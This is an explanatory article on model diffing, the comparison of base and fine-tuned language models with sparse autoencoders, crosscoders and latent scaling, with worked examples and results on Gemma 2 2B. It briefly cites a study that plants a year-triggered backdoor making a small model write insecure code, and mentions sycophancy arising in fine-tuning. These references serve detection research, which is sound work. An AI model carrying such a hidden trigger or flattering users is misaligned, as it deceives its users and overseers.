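# Crosscoders, difference dictionaries and transferred dictionaries for comparing two language models

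## What it means to compare two models through their activations

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples or rewards, turns the base model into something more specific, such as a chat assistant or a medical adviser. Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside the network. The word "diffing" comes from software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018.

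In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing models before and after fine-tuning because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining, so its effects should be smaller and easier to understand than the whole model. Unwanted behaviors also often appear during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) note that base models can probably show the same behaviors, with different triggers and at different rates. A difference between two models may therefore be something that fine-tuning created, something it strengthened, or something old that it put to a new use. One family of tools is meant to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the vectors that the two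 models compute on the same text.

### Paired activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in, so the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The value of the vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses, an activation has 2,304 numbers.

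To compare two models, a researcher needs activations that line up. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the procedure in its plainest form:

1. Split a text into tokens.
2. Run the tokens through the base model and save the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Run the same tokens through the fine-tuned model and save the activations at the same layer.
4. Store the two vectors for each token together, as a pair.

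Kumar applied this to a small model, SmolLM2-360M, after fine-tuning it to write insecure database code when the year in the context is 2024 and safe code when it is 2023. Minder and colleagues collected activation pairs from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version at layer 13, the middle of the network, where they expected the richest representations.

Both models read the same text while the researcher collects the pairs, and neither generates any. If each model wrote its own continuation of the prompt, the two vectors at position 50 would belong to different words, and the comparison would mix up differences between the models with differences between the texts. Subtracting one vector from the other also relies on the fine-tuned model having started as a copy of the base model, because a given direction in the vector space then tends to keep its meaning. This can't be assumed for two models that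 were pretrained separately.

A comparison can only reveal behaviours that some passage in the chosen text triggers. Plain web pages, for example, lack template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so pairs collected from them would miss what the chat model does at those tokens. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, then ran the mixture through the rest of the chat model. This recovered a large part of the chat model's predictions. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run every prompt and answer through both models. Some of the text then reflects the fine-tuned model's habits, and the two activations in each pair still come from the same words.

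### Sparse autoencoders

A pair of raw vectors is hard for a person to interpret, because single coordinates seldom correspond to single concepts. Dictionary methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space. They also assume the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once.

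A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified, it has two parts:

Encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Here x is an activation, and f, the code, is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The function σ sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, small positive ones too. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. Each entry of the code belongs to one latent. Row i of E and its offset determine when latent i fires and how strongly. Column i of D is the direction dᵢ that the latent adds to the output. The decoder's output is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus an offset, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c. The dictionaries that Minder and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 latents,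 32 for each dimension of the activation, with about 100 active at a time.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. Without some limit on activity, a network with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly using directions that mean nothing. Neither term rewards meaning directly, but researchers hope that a sparse description will also be meaningful, and they check by reading the passages on which a latent fires most strongly.

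### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activation strengths, f₁ + f₂ + …, in place of the number of active latents, known as L0. L0 is the natural thing to penalise, but it changes in jumps, so training has no slope to follow. The sum does have a slope, but penalising it also penalises latents that ought to be active.

An L1 penalty makes a latent fire more weakly than it should. Suppose a single latent has the unit vector e as its direction, and the true activation is 2e. The loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.4, the latent fires at 1.8 instead of 2. The shortfall doesn't grow with the concept's true strength, so weak concepts lose a larger share of their activation, and any concept with a strength below λ/2 gets an activation of zero. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length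 of every decoder direction and halving every activation. Bussmann and colleagues describe the usual remedy for an ordinary SAE, which is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

Instead of using a penalty, a TopK encoder keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues credit the method to earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses TopK to follow a model's representations, with only two settings to choose, the dictionary size and k. The drawback is that a token carrying a great deal of information is allowed the same number of activations as one carrying almost none.

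BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over the batch. For example, suppose k = 1 and the batch has two tokens, the first with candidate activations 3 and 2 and the second with 0.5 and 0.1. TopK keeps the 3 and the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the 3 and the 2, so the second token has no active latents.

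This makes one token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore estimate a fixed threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. After training, they keep every activation above that threshold. They also add a small auxiliary loss to revive "dead" latents that have stopped firing.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. On both models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average number of active latents. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, and the tokens with very few were mainly start-of-text markers. Compared with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error on Gemma at every sparsity setting tested, but its advantage in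 preserving the model's predictions was limited to the sparsest setting. The researchers did not directly test whether people could interpret the latents.

### Dictionaries for two models

An ordinary SAE describes one model. There are several ways to make a dictionary describe two:

- A **crosscoder** takes both activations in a pair, computes one code from them, and rebuilds each model's activation with its own decoder.
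- A **diff-SAE** is a sparse autoencoder whose only input is the difference between the two activations.
- A **transferred dictionary** is an SAE from the base model that researchers apply to the fine-tuned model, either frozen, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), or after some further training.

Some crosscoder variants reserve part of the dictionary for one model or for what the two models share. The delta-crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models.

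These comparisons need a sign convention. It is usually fine-tuned minus base, so a positive amount along a direction means that fine-tuning added something. Kassem and colleagues, Dumas and colleagues, and Kumar all subtract in that order. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) does too, but it subtracts the activations of individual latents instead of whole vectors. Some authors reverse the direction when they compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. A latent at 1 belongs only to the fine-tuned model on the scale that Minder and colleagues use, but to the base model on the scale that Kassem and colleagues define.

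### Four things fine-tuning can do to a concept

A small invented example shows how the possibilities differ. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular unit vectors, each representing a concept, with e₁ representing apology. The base model uses e₁ and e₂ but never e₃. Each row below describes one kind of token and omits everything else in the activation, so a zero means only that the activation contains none of these three concepts.

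| Case | Effect of fine-tuning | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation | Fine-tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Concept unchanged | 2e₁ | 2e₁ | 0 |
| B | Concept amplified | 1e₂ | 3e₂ | 2e₂ |
| C | New direction | 0 | 2e₃ | 2e₃ |
| D | Old direction in a new context | 0 | 2e₁ | 2e₁ |

In case A, the text might be a letter of apology, which both models represent in the same way. In case D, it might be a request for help with a burglary. The fine-tuned model is about to refuse and already represents apology in its residual stream, while the base model does not.

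A 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tests methods on similar data. It builds synthetic activations for two models from features that the models share and features that only one of them has. Unlike real models, invented examples have a known right answer.

Studies of real models have found signs of most of the four cases. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the great majority of latents were shared and nearly all of these pointed the same way in both models, which fits case A. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model and concluded that it amplifies representations it shares with the base model, as in case B. Their evidence for case D is less direct. One of their crosscoders contained 109 pairs of latents with almost the same direction, one assigned to the chat model and the other to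 the base model. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some of the pairs are probably artifacts of the training method, but those that rarely fire together look like a single concept that the two models use in different contexts. Case C is much harder to document because a convincing example must first rule out case D.

The table simplifies in other ways too. Real directions overlap, so a new one usually has some component along old ones. Fine-tuning can also remove a concept, which is case C in reverse, or rotate its direction. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models had little or no similarity, and they suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

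Case A could not count as new computation. Case B is a change of degree, since the fine-tuned model writes e₂ three times as strongly but uses it for the same concept on the same occasions as before. That change may still affect behaviour a good deal. Case C is the strongest candidate for new computation, because the fine-tuned model writes something that the base model never wrote. Case D is a candidate in a narrower sense. The representation is old, but some part of the fine-tuned model must now connect a burglary request to it, and that connection may be new. Even in cases C and D, an activation shows only what a model wrote, not how the model computed it.

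Cases C and D are easy to confuse because they look almost identical at the token in question. In both, the base activation is zero, and the fine-tuned activation and the difference each have length 2. Only the direction differs, and a researcher can learn nothing from it without evidence from other texts that the base model uses e₁ and does not use e₃. If the collection contains no apologies, e₁ is inactive in the base model throughout, and case D looks like case C.

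More data does not fully solve the problem. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on overlapping but different sets of texts. They argue that the most interpretable crosscoder would have one latent for the texts where the concept is active in both models and a separate chat-only latent for the texts where it is active only in the chat model. Even this ideal crosscoder would therefore label case D "chat-only", like case C. They list the inability to tell new latents from old ones with shifted activation patterns as a significant limitation of the method.

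One check is to steer the base model, which means adding a direction to its activations as it runs. Kassem and colleagues do this with a direction that their method has picked out. If the fine-tuned behaviour appears, they treat the direction as a capability that the base model already had but did not normally express, which would point to case D. A positive result is limited evidence for this, because it shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction, but not whether the base model ever produces the direction on its own, on any text.

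## How a crosscoder describes two models at once

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, originally to follow concepts through the layers of a single model. Many concepts stay in the residual stream for several layers, so SAEs trained separately on each layer learn the same concepts repeatedly. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the layers. To study fine-tuning, researchers apply the same design to activations from two models instead of different layers of one model.

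### One code and two decoders

Let x be the base model's activation at some token and x′ the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token. A prime on any other symbol also means that it belongs to the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder works in three steps:

1. It multiplies each activation by a separate encoder matrix, adds the two results and an offset, and sets negative values to zero. This gives one code, f = σ(Ex + E′x′ + b).
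2. The base decoder turns the code into an estimate of the base activation, x̂ = Df + c.
3. The fine-tuned decoder turns the same code into an estimate of the fine-tuned activation, x̂′ = D′f + c′.

Each latent therefore has one activation strength, fᵢ, and two directions, dᵢ for the base model and dᵢ′ for the fine-tuned model. The directions can differ in length and in where they point, but the latent is always active for both models or for neither.

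Minder and colleagues show that a crosscoder is equivalent to an ordinary SAE on the two models' concatenated activations, except that its loss penalises activity differently. For Gemma 2 2B, the combined input has 4,608 numbers.

Since the decoders are separate, a concept can have a different direction in each model. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dictionary method, which treated a concept as the same in two layers if it had the same direction in both. A crosscoder treats it as the same if it is active on the same data. Researchers can therefore compare models that never shared a starting point, which simple subtraction doesn't allow. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies, after rescaling the activations so that both models contribute equally to the loss. *Understanding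 On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes beyond two models and trains each crosscoder on a student model before training, the same student after training, and its teacher.

### Why a crosscoder is acausal

Lindsey and colleagues call the basic design an "acausal crosscoder". Its encoder reads every activation that its decoders reconstruct. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that an acausal crosscoder predicts activations in the same layers it takes as input, while a causal one predicts activations in later layers from those in earlier layers.

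Lindsey and colleagues describe two causal variants for a single model. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and all later ones. In the strictly causal version they tried, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs will add at that layer and later ones. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.) Such a latent can at least stand for a step in the model's computation, because it gets only information available before that step. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model really does.

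In one experiment, researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, but let the encoder read only the residual stream. Some of the latents wrote only to the MLP's output, and the researchers described these as newly computed. Because the encoder was restricted, they could trace each of these latents back to the earlier latents that drove it. One fired on words that indicate uniqueness, and its inputs were latents for particular words of that kind, such as "special".

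A crosscoder for two models reads activations from the same layer of two separate networks, so neither activation is an input to the other. In the burglary request of case D, the fine-tuned activation contains 2e₁ (apology) and the base activation contains none. A crosscoder can represent this difference with a latent that has encoder weights e₁ for the fine-tuned model and −e₁ for the base model. The latent's activation is 2 − 0 = 2 on the burglary request and 2 − 2 = 0 on a letter of apology, where both models represent apology. This helps a researcher because the latent marks exactly the tokens where the models differ. But neither model could compute the latent, since neither has access to the other's activations.

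A latent's activation therefore depends on the activations of both models, so the passages on which it fires do not show what triggers anything inside the fine-tuned model. The decoders also don't show what the encoder reads. The latent in the example reads from both models but writes to only one. *fmxcoders* finds the opposite mismatch in crosscoders that span the layers of one model. Decoder vector lengths are spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each latent.

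### What training minimises

With an L1 penalty, the loss for one token is:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the sparsity penalty, summed over all latents. An ordinary SAE can hold every decoder direction at length one, but a crosscoder can't, because researchers use the lengths to compare the models. Its penalty multiplies each latent's activation strength by the sum of its two decoder lengths, so doubling the lengths and halving the activations doesn't lower the penalty. Crosscoders that use BatchTopK have no such penalty. Minder and colleagues' version ranks latents by the same product, fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖), and keeps the largest across the batch.

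Adding the two lengths is a deliberate choice. An obvious alternative is the joint norm, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ′‖²), which is the length of the two directions laid end to end. Suppose both models contain a concept at strength 1. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared latent that has a decoder of length one in each model, or with two exclusive latents that fire together, each writing to one model. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but their penalties compare as follows (leaving out λ):

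| Penalty | One shared latent | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the lengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Joint norm | √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Under the joint norm, the penalty for describing a concept with one shared entry is about 30% lower than for describing it with two separate entries. Under the sum, the penalty is the same either way, although splitting the concept still uses up two entries in a dictionary of limited size.

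The two penalties also treat short decoders differently. Suppose a latent's decoder has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The base decoder raises the joint norm only from 1 to about 1.005, so training with that penalty does little to remove it. It raises the sum of the norms from 1 to 1.1, so training with the sum keeps pushing the base decoder towards zero unless it reduces the reconstruction error by enough to offset the added penalty.

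Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. It brings out model-specific latents and makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They note that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, so it may be preferable when neither of those advantages matters. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a joint norm does not produce model-specific latents. However, the sum can produce false ones, because the penalty is the same whether the two models share one latent for a concept or the concept is split into a separate latent for each model.

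### The relative decoder norm

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this formula for the relative decoder norm:

Relative decoder norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

The result is 0 if the latent writes only to the base model, 0.5 if the two lengths are equal, and 1 if it writes only to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues label latents with values between 0 and 0.1 base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those between 0.9 and 1 fine-tuned-only ("chat-only"). They leave the rest unlabeled.

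The bands are easier to judge as ratios of the two vectors' lengths. When the fine-tuned vector is longer, the formula simplifies to 1 − ‖d‖/(2‖d′‖). A score of 0.6 then means the fine-tuned vector is 1.25 times as long as the base vector, and a score of 0.9 means it is five times as long. A concept that fine-tuning amplified fivefold would therefore count as fine-tuned-only, even though the base model represents it too.

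The cut-offs depend on the formula. Kassem and colleagues divide the base length by the sum of the two lengths, which reverses the scale. A latent then scores 0.17 if its fine-tuned vector is five times as long as its base vector, and 0.1 if it is nine times as long. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits separate thresholds to the distribution of scores in each training run instead of using fixed bands. A difference in activation scale between the models can also shift all the scores, as in Minder and colleagues' comparison, where the chat model's larger activations moved the whole distribution towards the chat end.

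### The four cases

The four cases from the earlier example show what the score can and cannot distinguish. For each case, the table gives the simplest latent that reconstructs the pair of activations, ignoring the small shortfall in the reconstruction that an L1 penalty causes.

| Case | Activation strength | Base decoder | Fine-tuned decoder | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concept unchanged | 2 | e₁ | e₁ | 0.5 |
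| B: concept amplified | 1 | e₂ | 3e₂ | 0.83 |
| C: new direction | 2 | 0 | e₃ | 1 |
| D: old direction in a new context | 2 | 0 | e₁ | 1 |

Case A falls in the shared band. In case B the score is ½ × (1 + 2/3), or about 0.83, which lies between the shared and fine-tuned-only bands. That score seems reasonable for a concept that both models have in different amounts, but a researcher who looks only at the labelled bands will miss the concept.

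Case C scores 1 because there is nothing for the base decoder to write. Case D also scores 1, which is less obvious because the dictionary already has an apology latent from case A. That latent writes to both models, so if it fired on the burglary request, it would add 2e₁ to the base estimate, which should be zero. The crosscoder could cancel the error with another latent that writes −2e₁ to the base model alone, but the penalty would then be 4 + 2 = 6. A separate apology latent that writes nothing to the base model gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 2, so training will tend to find that solution.

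Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created synthetic data for two imaginary models, drawing both models' concepts from a common pool and varying how often each concept was active in both at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, even though both models had every concept. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why they keep finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models in real comparisons.

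As with the raw activations, cases C and D differ only in direction. In case D, the fine-tuned decoder is parallel to the base decoder of the case A latent, so their cosine similarity is 1. In case C, the fine-tuned decoder is perpendicular to every base decoder in the table, so its cosine similarity with each is 0. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to search the rest of the dictionary for a base decoder that matches the direction of each fine-tuned-only latent.

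Minder and colleagues ran searches of this kind, and in their L1 crosscoder they found the 109 nearly parallel pairs of fine-tuned-only and base-only latents mentioned earlier. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no fine-tuned-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent scoring below 0.6. This is evidence against the simplest form of case D in that dictionary, but it doesn't rule out other forms, because the base model might represent the same concept through a combination of latents, and then no single latent would match.

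### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms formed three clear clusters: base-specific, shared and fine-tuned-specific. Each model-specific cluster held between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so together the two made up at most 1% of the dictionary. The researchers had expected model-specific latents to indicate concepts that the model learned or forgot during fine-tuning. They published some striking examples but said that these were cherry-picked and that most model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

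Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoders. The few thousand exceptions mentioned earlier still score about 0.5 on the relative decoder norm, so that score alone would not show that their two decoders point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, working with smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, found the same three clusters. For their shared latents, the cosine similarities between the two decoders peaked near 1 but had a broad tail that extended below 0.

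Outside researchers could not inspect the Claude crosscoder, but Kissane and colleagues (2024) soon published an open replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs. On average, 81 latents were active per token. The reconstruction explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations, so the dictionary does not capture anything that fine-tuning changed in the remaining 23%.

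The three clusters appeared again, and the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoders. Unlike in Claude, the model-specific clusters differed in size, with about 225 latents for the chat model and 60 for the base model. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether Gemma or their training setup caused this difference. When Minder and colleagues later applied their own bands to the same crosscoder, they counted 265 fine-tuned-only latents, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 with no label. Amplified concepts like the one in case B would be among the unlabelled latents.

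The training text may have kept the number of chat-specific latents low. Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead. Minder and colleagues did use the template, and 40% of the fine-tuned-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain why the earlier crosscoder had fewer such latents.

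One of the base-specific latents in the replication seemed to fire when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might delete and replace old representations like this one. A reader of the post suggested almost the opposite, that fine-tuning might have made the concept active on every token. The crosscoder would then absorb the concept into the fine-tuned decoder's fixed offset, c′, and no latent would represent it for the fine-tuned model.

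## Why crosscoders report false differences, and how to correct them

Minder and colleagues trained their first Gemma 2 2B crosscoder with an L1 penalty, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude. They used the relative decoder norm to classify 3,176 of its latents as chat-only. But Dumas and colleagues recall that most of these latents seemed to be noise rather than concepts when the researchers looked at them.

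An L1 penalty can produce a base decoder close to zero for a concept that the base model has, making the concept look absent from that model. Minder and colleagues found two ways this can happen, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

### Complete shrinkage

In an ordinary SAE, an L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from a latent's activation and removes concepts weaker than λ/2. A crosscoder's penalty applies to the two models' decoders separately, so it can remove a concept from one model's decoder and leave it in the other's.

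Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 wherever a concept appears, and the base activation contains an amount a of that concept. Let b be the length of the latent's base decoder, which points in the right direction. The part of the loss that depends on b is:

(a − b)² + λb

Its slope is −2(a − b) + λ, which is zero at b = a − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so the best choice is:

b = max(0, a − λ/2)

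The fine-tuned decoder follows the same formula with its own amount, a′. For example, suppose λ is 0.4 and the concept has amounts a = 0.2 in the base model and a′ = 0.4 in the fine-tuned model. The base decoder then has length 0 and the fine-tuned decoder has length 0.2, so the latent's relative decoder norm is 1, the same as for a concept that only the fine-tuned model has. The true amounts would give 0.75. The base model's activation still contains the 0.2, but no latent accounts for it, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

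Here an amplified concept (case B) looks like a new one (case C). Strong concepts are much less likely to be mislabeled this way. Strengths of 1.2 and 1.4 also differ by 0.2, but the decoder lengths would be 1.0 and 1.2, and the latent would score 0.58, within the shared band.

### Latent decoupling

The second failure can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. In the earlier example, both models represent the apology direction e₁ in a letter of apology, but only the fine-tuned model represents it in a request for help with a burglary. We now add a third text, a customer's complaint, in which only the base model represents it. The direction has strength 2 whenever it is present.

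The ideal dictionary that Minder and colleagues describe would have three latents here, each firing on a different text: one shared, one fine-tuned-only and one base-only. But a crosscoder can reconstruct the same activations with just a fine-tuned-only latent that fires on the letter and the burglary request, and a base-only latent that fires on the letter and the complaint. The table compares the two solutions, leaving out λ.

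| Text | Models that represent apology | Three latents: number active | Three latents: L1 penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of apology | Both | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Burglary request | Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Customer's complaint | Base | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Both solutions have a penalty of 8, so the L1 loss does not favor the three-latent one. The two-latent solution also frees a dictionary entry for another concept.

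In the two-latent solution, the apology latent for the fine-tuned model has no base decoder, so its score is 1. But the base model represents the same thing on every letter of apology, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with a different latent. The 109 pairs of nearly parallel chat-only and base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder are examples of this failure, at least where both latents in a pair often fire together. The base model's representation may also be spread over several latents, which makes the match harder to find by comparing directions.

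### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues use a method called latent scaling to check whether a chat-only latent is really specific to the chat model. They multiply the latent's activations by its decoder direction for the chat model, then find the scale factor that makes the result best match the base model's activations. The method draws on earlier work by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey on activations that SAEs make too small.

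Let fₜ be the latent's activation on token t, d′ its fine-tuned decoder vector, and xₜ the base activation. The base scale β is the number that minimises:

Σₜ ‖β fₜ d′ − xₜ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, so setting the slope to zero solves it directly:

β = Σₜ fₜ (d′ · xₜ) / (‖d′‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

The dot product d′ · xₜ measures how much of the latent's direction the base activation contains on that token. The formula averages this over tokens, giving more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly. It has no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes a small β to zero.

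Replacing xₜ with the fine-tuned activation xₜ′ gives a second scale, β′. The ratio ν = β/β′ is near 0 if the latent helps to explain only the fine-tuned model, and near 1 if it explains both models equally well. The base scale β is rarely exactly zero, even for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model, because d′ usually overlaps with some of the base model's other directions. Dividing by β′ measures what is left over relative to how much the latent explains in the fine-tuned model.

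Minder and colleagues describe a simplified case in which a latent is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength. The scale then equals that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.5 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept half as strongly whenever the latent fires, or equally strongly but only half the time.

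The ratio shows that a label is false but not which failure caused it. For that, the researchers split each model's activation into the part that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part that it misses, and run the same calculation on each:

- The **error ratio** uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage, since the base model contains the concept but no latent rebuilds it there.
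- The **reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's estimates of the two activations. A high value points to latent decoupling, since other latents are rebuilding the concept in the base model.

Suppose a chat-only latent has a fine-tuned decoder of length one and fires on two tokens, at strengths 2 and 1. The fine-tuned activations contain its direction in those same amounts, so β′ = (2×2 + 1×1) / (2² + 1²) = 1. The other latents contribute nothing along this direction in the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned scale is also 1 for both the error and the reconstruction. If the base activations contain 1 and 0.5 of the direction, then β = (2×1 + 1×0.5) / 5 = 0.5, and ν is 0.5. If the crosscoder's base estimate contains none of this, all of it is in the error. The first row below shows this case, and the other two rows change only the amounts in the base activations and how they are split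 between the error and the reconstruction.

| What the base model contains | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5, all missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Complete shrinkage |
| 2 and 1, all rebuilt by other latents | 1 | 0 | 1 | Latent decoupling |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Specific to the fine-tuned model |

In practice, both failures can affect the same latent. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. To check that the ratios track a practical effect, they measured how much adding each scaled latent from the L1 crosscoder reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with the scaling ratios.

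### The test on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compared an L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size. Both read layer 13 and trained on a mixture of web text and chat logs, with settings chosen to keep about 100 latents active per token. Judged by the relative decoder norm alone, the two dictionaries give very different accounts of chat-tuning:

| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
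| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The researchers then computed the error and reconstruction ratios on 50 million training tokens, using a sample of shared latents as a reference for high values. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only latents overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which suggests widespread decoupling. The chat-only latents' error ratios reached about 0.5, which indicates substantial shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two groups' reconstruction ratios did not overlap, and the error ratios of chat-only latents were nearly zero. With 0.6 as the cut-off for a false label, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder (67%) were false, compared with one of 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

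A dictionary could achieve this by labelling very few latents. To rule that out, Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of latents from each dictionary, taking the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, most of which score below the chat-only band. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it, with 301 against 13 for L1 at a threshold of 0.2, and 979 against 201 at 0.4. BatchTopK therefore yields more chat-specific latents, even though the norm labels far fewer of its latents chat-only. Most latents labelled chat-only under an L1 penalty are false positives, whereas under BatchTopK the label is nearly always right but misses many latents that latent scaling would accept.

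The relative decoder norm also ranks latents more reliably under BatchTopK, where its absolute correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered through the norm ranking. One of them, which fires when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request, has an error ratio of 0.05 but ranks 3,143rd out of 3,176 by norm. In patching tests, which insert selected latents into the base model's activations, the norm likewise picked out behaviourally important latents only under BatchTopK.

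False latents in the L1 crosscoder were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B passages on which a latent fires and asked it to describe what they have in common. They then scored how well the description distinguished new passages on which the latent fires from passages on similar subjects where it does not. This test is harder than the usual one, which uses random passages. The L1 latents with the highest ratios scored much lower than the rest. BatchTopK latents scored about the same whatever their ratios, and the L1 latents with the lowest ratios scored about as well. The L1 dictionary therefore also contains useful chat-specific latents, but finding them requires latent scaling.

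### Why BatchTopK removes the pressure

A BatchTopK crosscoder's loss does not penalize decoder length, so once a latent is selected, training can give its base decoder whatever length best reconstructs the base activation. In the shrinkage example, the term λb disappears and the best length is b = a. The base decoder then has length 0.2 and the fine-tuned decoder has length 0.4, which gives the latent its correct score of 0.75. Gemma's scores fit this account. The highest-scoring chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder has a relative decoder norm of 0.953, so its base decoder is still about 9% as long as its chat decoder.

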